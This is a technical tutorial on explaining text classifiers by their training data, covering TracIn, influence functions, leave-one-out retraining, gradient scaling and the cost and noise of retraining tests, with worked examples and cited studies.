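# Explaining and perturbing text classifiers with TracIn and other training-data attribution scores

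## What it means to explain a prediction by its training data

Training-data attribution scores a machine-learning model's training examples by their effect on something the model does. Here the model is a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and the goal is to explain a single decision, such as why it labeled a film review negative or a comment abusive. An attribution method returns a ranked list of training texts. Researchers use these lists to look for wrong labels and accidental patterns in the data, and to choose which training texts to delete, mask or rewrite. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, one of the best-known methods.

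Our example is a short review, "we never feel anything for these characters", from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labeled sentences from film reviews. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use it to illustrate explanation methods in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, and suppose that a classifier gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.95. We call the review the test example because its classification is the one we want to explain, whether or not it belongs to an official test set.

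The classifier has parameters, often many millions of numbers, which training adjusts to reduce the loss. The loss is a number that is larger the less probability the model gives to the label in question, commonly the negative logarithm of that probability. At a probability of 0.95 the loss is about 0.05, and at 0.5, where the classifier is undecided, it is 0.69. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. A training step computes the gradient for a training example, or more often for a small batch of them, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

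A training step that lowers the loss on another negative review also changes the loss on the test example, because the model uses the same parameters for both texts. Training-data attribution tries to measure that change.

### Words in the review, or examples in the training set

Input attribution, an older and more familiar kind of explanation, scores the words of the test review by their effect on the prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a standard method. Each word enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, takes the dot product of that gradient with the embedding, and flips the sign. A word's score is positive if it supports the predicted label and negative if it counts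 against it. In the example, "never" might get a high score and "feel" a low one.

Input attribution and training-data attribution use closely related mathematics, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out. Input attribution differentiates a trained model's output with respect to the text and assigns credit or blame to parts of that text. Gradient-based training-data attribution differentiates with respect to the parameters, once for the test example and once for each training example, and compares the gradients to assign credit or blame to the training examples.

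Han and colleagues argue that word scores may show which words mattered but not why, which a person debugging a model needs to know. If "never" pushes the classifier towards "negative", the reason lies in its training data, perhaps a few hundred negative reviews that contain the word. A list of training reviews, however, does not show which words in the test text led to the decision.

Han and colleagues tested whether word-importance scores agree with training-example influence scores on BERT, a pretrained language network that they had adapted to two tasks. They deleted one word from a test text, recomputed the influence of every training example, and counted how many of the top 0.1% stayed there. In film-review sentiment, 84% stayed after they deleted a word of middling importance, but only 65% after they deleted the word that most supported the prediction, as one would expect if the two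 methods agreed. The second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, did not show this pattern. Deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list more (33% stayed) than deleting the word that most supported it (46% stayed). The samples were small, with 50 test texts for sentiment and 30 for inference, but the results suggest that agreement between the two kinds of score on an easy task does not guarantee agreement on a harder one.

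### What "influential" can claim

Even when an explanation considers only training data, the word "influential" can refer to different claims, and one can be true while another is false. Each claim has its own test, a perturbation that deliberately changes the training data or the test text.

| The claim | How to test it | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on this example lowered the test loss at the time | Replay the training steps and record the test loss before and after each use of the example | The training set and the order of the steps |
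| The prediction would change had the example been absent | Change the training set and train again | The test text |
| The model relies on this phrase when it reads the test text | Alter the test text and run the model again | The trained parameters |

Pruthi and colleagues start from an idealised score for each training example, which adds up how much the loss on a test example falls whenever a step uses that training example. Suppose the classifier begins undecided about a test review, with a loss of 0.69, and finishes with a loss of 0.05. If every step uses exactly one training example, the scores for all the training examples sum to the whole drop, 0.64. If steps using one training review lowered the loss from 0.40 to 0.36 and later from 0.12 to 0.11, that review would account for 0.05 of the drop. Pruthi and colleagues call an example with a positive score a proponent and one with a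 negative score an opponent.

Measuring exactly how much each training example reduced the loss on a test example would require replaying the whole training run and checking that loss at every step. Real training steps also use batches, so a measured fall in loss can't be credited to a single example in the batch. TracIn instead approximates each example's contribution by taking dot products of training and test gradients at a few checkpoints.

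A training example can lower the test loss at one step without being necessary to the finished model, since another review might have caused the same drop a few steps later. Checking whether it was necessary requires training without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines leave-one-out influence, which most of the field uses as its reference, as the test loss of a model trained without the example minus the test loss of a model trained on all the data. Computing this for each of 10,000 training reviews requires 10,001 models. In practice it requires many more, because two models trained on identical data can differ on the same review when they start from different random parameters and see the data in a different order. A single pair of models is therefore weak evidence, and halving the uncertainty about one example's effect takes about four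 times as many training runs.

Leave-one-out also gives odd results when the training data contain duplicates. If the training set holds the same scathing review twice, deleting one copy may change nothing because the other remains. Both copies then score close to zero, even though deleting the pair would shift the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a defect in leave-one-out itself, whereas *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats the effect of removal as the gold standard. Both positions seem defensible because they suit different purposes. The near-zero score is useful for deciding whether a document can be removed without consequence, but misleading for finding where the classifier picked up a habit.

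Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score is well defined only once we specify the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the training data, and the training process that turns that change into a new model. This is one reason why scores can disagree with actual retraining. The choice of behaviour matters because the same change can look large on one measure and small on another. For example, if removing a training review raises the test loss from 0.05 to 0.10, the loss doubles, but the probability of "negative" falls only from 0.95 to 0.90 and the predicted label stays the same.

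Other tests fall between replaying and full retraining. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) follow the recorded training run but leave the example out of one step, then continue with the remaining steps as logged. Comparing the result with the original model shows what that one use of the example contributed, without the noise of a new random start.

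The claim about a phrase in the test text can be checked without any training, by changing the text and running the same model again. The usual form of this check is erasure, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting the lowest-ranked words should not. For language models that receive outside information, such as a user's suggestion, *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) similarly treats a fresh run without the item as the reference standard for whether the item had any influence.

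Erasing phrases one at a time can miss two phrases that matter only jointly, so one may have to test combinations. The altered text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Few reviewers would write "We feel anything for these characters", and the output may reflect the odd wording more than the loss of "never". Madsen and colleagues raise a similar worry about SHAP, a popular input-attribution method, which depends on texts with masked words still being valid inputs.

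An attribution score applies to a whole training example, whose gradient mixes contributions from every word and from the label. If a test review and its top-ranked training review both contain the words "these characters", the score therefore doesn't establish that the classifier reacts to that phrase. Changing the phrase in the test review would show whether it matters when the model reads the review. To see whether the phrase mattered for what the model learned, one could change it in the training review and train the model again.

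### Estimating absence without retraining

Since leave-one-out retraining is so expensive, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. At the end of ideal training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out and the parameters are at rest. A little extra weight on one example upsets the balance, and the parameters move until it is restored. Removing the example is the same operation with a negative weight, −1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. The estimated rise in the test loss after removal is

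$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is the training example, *z*<sub>test</sub> is the test example, and *L* is the loss at the final parameters. The factors are easiest to follow from right to left:

- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the training example's loss, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. The pull tends to be strong for examples that the model still gets wrong.
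- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Its inverse converts a pull into a movement. Koh and Liang liken it to the resistance of the other training examples: where their loss hardly varies, a weak pull moves the parameters a long way, and where it curves steeply the same pull barely moves them.
- ∇*L*(*z*<sub>test</sub>) is the gradient of the test example's loss, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test loss.
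- 1/*n* is the training example's share of the average loss.

A positive result means that removal would raise the test loss, so the example supports the label in question.

Most of the computation goes into the inverse Hessian. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a classifier with 100 million parameters would need 10<sup>16</sup> entries, or some 40 petabytes at four bytes each. The work of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient directly, through a long series of products that each take less computation, but they must repeat the procedure for every new test example. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes per test text on one graphics card, even with eight of BERT-Base's twelve layers frozen and only 10,000 training examples.

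The derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum. Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, which meets both conditions. Deep text classifiers generally meet neither. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted, but this doesn't make the assumptions hold.

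### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two should be kept separate, and use an imagined system to show how far they can diverge. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

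Training-data attribution can fail in the same way. For the example review, a search engine that matched vocabulary could return a list of complaints about lifeless characters, all labelled negative. The list would look like an excellent explanation, but it would be the same for every classifier, even one with random parameters, because the search does not use the model. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Conversely, a faithful list may look baffling, and the baffling entries may be the useful ones if they expose an artefact, a pattern in the dataset that predicts the label without being a valid reason for it.

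Han and colleagues call influence functions "in a sense inherently 'faithful'" because the method works from the model's own gradients. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary of such arguments and think a claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as any other. That seems right here too, since many approximations separate the gradients from the final ranking. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simple enough to be useful will be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input. Anyone testing a TracIn ranking also has to specify which claim they are testing, because a ranking could record the loss changes during training quite accurately and still be a poor guide to what retraining would do, or to which words of the review moved the output.

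## How TracIn computes a score

TracIn starts from the idealised score introduced earlier, the total fall in test loss over the steps that used a training example. If θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the parameters before step *t*, and *z*<sub>t</sub> for the one training example that the step uses, the score of a training example *z* is

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \left[ L(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}}) - L(\theta_{t+1}, z_{\text{test}}) \right]$$

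Pruthi and colleagues took the idea for TracIn from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points by adding up its slope along the path between them. In TracIn, the path is the training run.

The scores sum to the whole change in test loss because the loss after one step is also the loss before the next. Every intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the first and last values survive:

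$$\sum_{z} \text{TracInIdeal}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = L(\theta_0, z_{\text{test}}) - L(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})$$

The arithmetic only requires that each step use a single example. Reading a score as that example's own contribution also requires assuming plain gradient descent, in which each step follows only the current example's gradient. Many training runs add momentum, which carries part of the earlier movement into the current step. The sum would still be correct, but the current example would get credit for movement that earlier examples caused. Hammoudeh and Lowd think that building momentum or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam into TracIn would make it much more complicated, while Pruthi and colleagues expected the practical formula to stay the same. The mismatch between plain gradient descent and the optimiser actually used is one reason why scores and retraining can disagree.

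### From a fall in loss to a dot product

The idealised score is impractical because it requires knowing the test text before training begins. TracIn replaces each measured fall in loss with an estimate. When a step is small, the test loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement of the parameters:

$$L(\theta_{t+1}, z_{\text{test}}) \approx L(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}}) + \nabla L(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}}) \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

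The error of this first-order approximation shrinks with the square of the step's length. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η<sub>t</sub>, the movement is −η<sub>t</sub>∇*L*(θ<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>t</sub>). Putting this into the approximation and adding up the steps that used *z* gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t \, \nabla L(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_t, z_{\text{test}})$$

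The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when a step that lowers the training example's loss also lowers the test loss, and negative when the step raises the test loss.

The calculation is easy to follow for a very small classifier, such as a logistic regression with three weights, one each for the words "great", "slow" and "plot". The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum *s* into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). All weights start at 0, so every text initially gets a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. The learning rate is 0.1, and the test text is "slow plot", labeled "negative".

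In this model, the gradient has an entry of 0 for each word not in the text. For each word in the text, the entry is +0.5 if the label is negative and −0.5 if the label is positive.

| Text | Label | Gradient (great, slow, plot) | Dot product with test gradient | TracIn score | Real fall in test loss after one step on this text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test: "slow plot" | negative | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | | | |
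| A: "slow" | negative | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | +0.025 | 0.0247 |
| B: "great plot" | positive | (−0.5, 0, −0.5) | −0.25 | −0.025 | −0.0253 |

A real step on A moves the weight of "slow" from 0 to −0.05. The probability of "negative" for the test text rises from 0.5 to about 0.512, and its loss falls from 0.6931 to 0.6685. The estimated drop of 0.025 is about 0.0003 too large because the loss doesn't change linearly over the step.

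B is an opponent even though "great plot" is a positive text with the right label. It scores negatively because it shares the word "plot" with a negative test text, so a list of opponents can include good data.

Suppose training takes a step on A and then a step on B. The second step cancels the first step's effect on the test text's loss, which returns to 0.6931. The idealised scores are +0.0247 for A and −0.0247 for B, which sum to zero, the total change in loss. The TracIn estimates are +0.0250 and −0.0244, which miss that total by 0.0006. If B comes first, the idealised scores become −0.0253 for B and +0.0253 for A, so even the idealised scores depend slightly on the order of the data.

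Pruthi and colleagues checked the first-order approximation on a network with 240,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each training step with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. The approximation would be less accurate with larger steps or a more sharply curved loss.

### Batches and checkpoints

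A training step on a batch averages the gradients of its examples. TracIn gives each example the part of the dot product that comes from its own gradient, divided by the batch size *b*. If A and B form a batch of two, A gets +0.0125 and B gets −0.0125. Their effects on the test text cancel, so its loss doesn't change, and dividing that change equally would give both examples zero and hide the difference between them.

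This version still needs the parameters at every step. The version that most people use, TracInCP, makes do with a few saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z_{\text{test}})$$

The scores add up approximately to the change in test loss only if the training run visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. Few applications meet these conditions. If a run makes sixty passes through the data and the analyst uses six checkpoints, the sum samples one pass in ten. The formula also leaves out the batch size. The scores are better read as a ranking than as amounts of loss. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

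One advantage of TracInCP over the step-by-step version is that it gives identical reviews identical scores, because it evaluates every training example at every checkpoint, regardless of which batch the example was in. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, step-by-step TracIn can give two identical reviews scores that differ by orders of magnitude if one came up when the loss was high and the other when it was low.

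For the same reason, the formula works whether or not *z* was in the training set, so an analyst can score a review that the model never saw. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as legitimate because the score estimates the effect the review would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. A high TracInCP score alone is therefore not evidence that the model learned anything from that text.

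TracIn scores also depend on which checkpoints are used. Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from the part of training where the loss falls steadily, and avoiding the erratic start and the end, where the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step TracIn than the last checkpoint did. The number of checkpoints varies widely in recent work. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that uses three checkpoints, chosen where the loss on held-out data drops substantially. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) combines five checkpoints from each of twenty training runs on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. It averages the scores over the runs, which reduces the effect of any one random start.

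### Why large gradients dominate

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, split the dot product at each checkpoint into three factors. They put a minus sign in front of the whole sum; the signs here follow Pruthi and colleagues. If *f* is the model's raw output, before its conversion into a probability, then

$$\nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial f(z)} \;\times\; \big[\nabla f(z) \cdot \nabla f(z_{\text{test}})\big] \;\times\; \frac{\partial L(z_{\text{test}})}{\partial f(z_{\text{test}})}$$

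- The training-loss term is the rate at which the training example's loss changes with the output. With two labels its size is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the example's own label. Its sign depends on the label.
- The similarity term measures how much a parameter change that moves the output for one text also moves the output for the other. In the three-word classifier it is simply the number of words that the texts share.
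- The test-loss term has size 1 − *p* for the test text. It is the same for every training example, so at a single checkpoint it can't change the order of the list, but it determines how much each checkpoint counts in the sum.

The product is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.25 for B. With more than two labels, the loss terms become lists with one entry per label and the similarity term becomes a table, but the product is interpreted the same way.

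The training-loss term can outweigh the similarity term. Suppose that at some checkpoint the model gives one training review's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another review's wrong label a probability of 0.02. Their training-loss terms have sizes of 0.01 and 0.98, so the wrongly labelled review will outrank the other even if its similarity to the test review is only a fiftieth as large. The same will happen for most other test reviews, so the same few training texts recur in explanations of unrelated predictions and are of little use for understanding any one of them.

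Conversely, examples that the model has learned well look unimportant, which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They prove that for the usual loss with two labels, a lower loss always means a smaller training-loss term. To find out how much harm this does, they built an image task in which they knew which training examples caused a prediction. They trained a network to tell 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes apart, and included 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane" in the training data. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always answered "aeroplane", so those 150 images were clearly responsible.

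Although the task was designed to be easy, none of the standard methods, tested over 30 trained networks, reliably ranked zeros among the five most influential training images for a new zero. TracInCP did best, but it failed too. The networks had learned the zeros so quickly that the loss on zeros was usually several orders of magnitude below the loss on photographs.

### Dividing out the size of the gradient

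The common remedy is to scale every gradient to length one before taking the dot product, which turns the dot product into a cosine:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \frac{\nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z) \rVert \; \lVert \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z_{\text{test}}) \rVert}$$

For a classifier with two labels and one raw output, the size of the training-loss term cancels, leaving only the sign and the direction. In the worked example, the cosine is 0.71 for A and −0.5 for B, although their dot products were equal in size. B's cosine is smaller in size because half of B's squared length comes from "great", which the test text doesn't contain.

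In the experiment with the zeros, scaling consistently brought the planted images into the top five, and a standard measure of ranking quality improved by up to 25 times, depending on the method. Hammoudeh and Lowd also suggest scaling each layer separately. In another of their image tests, two layers with 0.04% of the parameters accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so a match in any other layer had little effect on the score.

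Evidence from text supports the same conclusion, though it is less controlled. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) applies TracIn to a classifier of offensive comments and reports that the cosine version tends to return training texts closer in meaning to the test text. In one case, the classifier rejected the harmless comment "that sounds fun my girlfriend loves to hunt". The most influential training example was "that sounds like bad coffee", labeled "not OK". That label looks doubtful, and a person cleaning the data would want to see it. However, closeness in meaning can make an explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful to the model.

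Scaling also discards the size of the gradients, which matters because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd stress, larger gradients move the parameters further. The scores no longer estimate a change in loss, and their sum is no longer meaningful. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) interprets the resulting cosine as favouring training examples that change the loss on the test example a lot relative to how much they change the loss overall. This makes it better suited to explaining a particular prediction than to finding the text that changed the model most.

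Readers have to check which version of TracIn a paper uses. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), for example, introduces the cosine formula as a fix and then calls it just "TracIn".

The cosine doesn't fix every weighting problem when a training example contains many predictions. A language model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, and a document's gradient combines the gradients of all its tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that each token's gradient has its own factor of 1 − *p*. A token that states the relevant fact may therefore have almost no weight in the total because the model already predicts it confidently. Scaling the document's gradient to length one doesn't change those proportions.

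Yu and colleagues taught a language model the outputs of 50 invented functions, using 50 documents on each and an equal number of decoys. They then tried to find the documents responsible for each answer. Plain dot products at one checkpoint recovered 1% of them. Removing the factor 1 − *p* from each token recovered 35%, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document recovered 30%, and doing both recovered 100%. A classifier that predicts one label per text has only one such factor, so the cosine should help it more than it helps a language model.

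### Shortcuts and cost

TracIn doesn't need the Hessian, the most computationally demanding part of influence functions, but it still needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. For 10,000 training texts and five checkpoints, that makes 50,000 gradients. If the classifier has 100 million parameters and each number takes four bytes, storing them takes 20 terabytes. Once they are stored, explaining a new test text takes only five more gradients and a search for the largest dot products. Nearly all the shortcuts reduce the size or number of stored gradients.

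Random projection compresses the gradients by multiplying each one by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which turns 100 million entries into perhaps a few thousand. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average, and its error shrinks as the compressed gradients get longer. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* uses 16,384 entries per checkpoint for a language model. At that length, the 20 terabytes become about 3.3 gigabytes, and the typical error in a cosine near zero is about 0.008. An error of that size won't change which training text ranks first if its score is well ahead, but it can easily reorder texts with similar scores.

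A second way to reduce computation is to use only the last layer. Its gradient is the product of two short lists, the layer's input and the error at its output. Pruthi and colleagues therefore avoid building the full gradient by multiplying the dot product of the two texts' inputs by the dot product of their errors. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this takes about 1,500 multiplications instead of about 590,000. The similarity term then compares only the representations just before the network's output, and the score omits any other route by which one text affected another. Yeh and colleagues argue that last-layer scores suffer from large contributions that cancel each other, while Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, favour the middle attention layers.

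One can also compute the score from a single checkpoint. Taking the dot product at the end of training gives Grad-Dot, which *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (2024) treats as a separate baseline beside TracInCP with ten checkpoints. Replacing the dot product with a cosine gives GradCos, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) explains. The final checkpoint is attractive because it is the model whose prediction needs explaining, but the low-loss penalty is also worst there. In the experiment with the zeros, methods that used only the final parameters did much worse than those that also used earlier ones. Vitel and Chhabra instead use the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data, which worked better than the final one in their tests.

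Some newer systems avoid the separate pass. *Traceprop* (2026) compresses and records the gradients during training, whereas TracIn has to store them or compute them again afterwards. The recording has to be planned before training starts.

### The experiments of 2020

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mostly measured something other than the influence of one text on another. They used self-influence, an example's score on itself:

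$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \lVert \nabla L(\theta_{t_i}, z) \rVert^2$$

Self-influence is never negative. It is large for examples that are hard to fit, and a wrong label can make an example hard to fit. Sorting the training set by self-influence should therefore put mislabeled examples at the top.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and a network that reached 93.4% accuracy on test images. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the training photographs to the wrong class to which a well-trained model gave the highest probability, which produces more realistic errors than random relabeling. Training on the mislabeled data cut test accuracy to 87.0%. They then computed self-influence from the last layer at every 30th checkpoint and compared the resulting ranking with those from influence functions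 and representer points, a method that writes the last layer's output as a weighted sum over training examples.

The first 10,000 photographs in the TracIn ranking, a fifth of the total, contained more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels. The first fifth of each of the other two rankings contained less than half. Correcting the errors found with TracIn also improved accuracy more than correcting those found with the other methods. Weighting the checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference, but the choice of checkpoints mattered. Using the 30th placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top of the ranking, while using the 150th placed more mislabelled trucks there, presumably because the network learned the classes at different times.

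TracIn also came first on MNIST, where the network was small enough for the methods to use all its parameters. The step-by-step version found errors slightly faster than the checkpoint version. The MNIST result is weaker evidence against influence functions, because Pruthi and colleagues used an approximation of them that was noisy and sometimes failed to converge.

Later tests broadly support using self-influence to detect wrong labels. On MNIST with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025) reports nearly the same result for its own method and TracIn, and both did better than influence functions and TRAK, which approximates the network by a linear model. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) found that TracIn did better than a rival score on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, and worse on Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images. On the easier set, the network may already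 have memorised some of the wrong labels by the first checkpoint, which came from the 20th pass through the data.

High self-influence in text has several possible causes. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) found higher average self-influence for jumbled text than for clean text in English, Hindi and Bengali, and also for English text from an unusual domain. Length can also affect the score. In the three-word classifier, B has twice the self-influence of A (0.05 against 0.025) only because B has two words and A has one.

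These results provide little evidence about whether TracIn explains predictions, because self-influence depends on the length of a single gradient, while an explanation depends on how two gradients align. Large gradients help expose wrong labels, but they make explanations worse by filling the lists of proponents with the same few outliers. If gradients are scaled to length one, every example has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself, so self-influence can no longer detect wrong labels. Yeh and colleagues preferred to judge scores by deleting examples and retraining, since that tests influence directly.

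Pruthi and colleagues also tried TracIn on other tasks, using data that included house prices and 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet, but they offered these as illustrations, not as an evaluation. For one task, they trained a text classifier on DBPedia, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, with 560,000 training and 70,000 test articles in 14 categories. The classifier, a simple network that works from word embeddings, labeled 95.5% of the articles correctly. They computed the TracIn scores from its last layer at six evenly spaced checkpoints.

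In the published example, the model correctly classified the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Second Spanish Republic, as "office-holder". Its three strongest opponents were articles about artists: Mikołaj Rej, a Polish poet and politician; Justin Jeffre, an American pop singer and politician; and David Kitt, an Irish musician whose father is a politician. Pruthi and colleagues concluded that such articles introduce a correlation between politicians and artists. To get a clear pattern, they had first removed the training articles that the model misclassified, because those had large gradients and appeared as proponents or opponents of many different test articles.

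The pattern may be real, but the article on Azaña doesn't contain the word "politician", and all four texts are also short biographies that open with a name and a date of birth in brackets. A score for the whole article can't separate these explanations. Altering the artists' articles and retraining the classifier would have tested both explanations, but Pruthi and colleagues did not do this.

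## Removing or rewriting top-ranked training examples and training again

A retraining test compares an attribution ranking with the behaviour of newly trained models. For the review "we never feel anything for these characters", an analyst ranks the training reviews by score, deletes the top *k*, trains a new classifier on the rest, and records the probability it gives to "negative". The analyst repeats the training with several random seeds, which fix random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, and averages the probabilities.

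The test also needs a control, because losing any data at all can make a classifier less confident. The usual control is to delete *k* random reviews and retrain in the same way. If p̄ stands for the average probability of the original label, the effect of the ranking is

$$\text{effect} = \bar{p}_{\text{random } k \text{ removed}} - \bar{p}_{\text{top } k \text{ removed}}$$

Suppose the average probability of "negative" is 0.95 with all the training data, 0.93 without 50 random reviews, and 0.60 without the 50 top-ranked ones. The ranking then accounts for 0.33 of the 0.35 drop.

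### Why removing one example is so noisy

The number of training runs needed depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between runs. Suppose that deleting one review lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.001 on average, and that the probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. With *R* runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/*R*), so 3,200 runs on each side are needed for the effect to be twice the standard error. If 50 such reviews have effects that add up, deleting them all lowers the probability by 0.05, and two runs on each side are enough, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

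*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that attribution scores predicted the behavior of retrained models much less well when only one example was removed, and suggests that the true effect of a single removal may be hard to measure at all. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) likewise warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs. Single removals do seem to have a predictable effect on average. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network was trained on measurements of concrete, and the predicted and actual outputs after single removals had a correlation close to zero. The predictions matched rather well once the outputs were averaged over a very large number of seeds.

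Pairing the runs is one way to reduce the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 removable training examples and 50 seeds. Each seed had one run on the full training set and one for each removed example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared initial parameters, data order and batches, except that the batch that lost an example had seven examples instead of eight. Much of the random variation is then common to both models and cancels out of the difference between them.

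Testing more predictions on the same retrained model is a poor substitute for retraining more times. As *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* points out, all the test examples share one training run, so their errors are correlated. A single run can by chance shift the probabilities of hundreds of reviews in the same direction.

Retraining with more random seeds doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, which can occur even without exact duplicates. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) gives the example of two neighbouring points that hold a class boundary in place, so that removing only one hardly moves the boundary. Similarly, if a classifier learns from 300 training reviews that "never feel" signals a negative review, deleting 50 of them leaves 250, and the prediction may not change.

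A small effect in a retraining test is therefore ambiguous, because the deleted reviews may have been irrelevant or similar reviews left in the training set may have made up for their loss. Deleting more of the top-ranked reviews, by increasing *k*, helps to distinguish these cases. TracInCP has an advantage here because it gives similar reviews similar scores, so it tends to rank redundant reviews close together.

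Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, avoided the ambiguity by removing a known group of training sentences first. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test sentences that only the model trained on all the data handled correctly, they checked whether the removed sentences had high attribution scores. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact.

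### Rankings also depend on the seed

The scores also change from run to run because they come from a trained model. Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured this in 2021 on small image classifiers, one for handwritten zeros and ones and the other for the letters A and B. They trained models that differed only in their initial parameters, scored every training image with each model, and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

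On the digits, the correlation between models was 0.83 for TracInCP, 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.01 for influence functions. The top tenth of the TracInCP ranking overlapped by 56% between models, compared with 19% for leave-one-out retraining and 10% expected by chance. When only the order of the data changed, the TracInCP overlap rose to 79%. The idealised TracIn score, which depends on when the model trained on each image, overlapped by only 19%.

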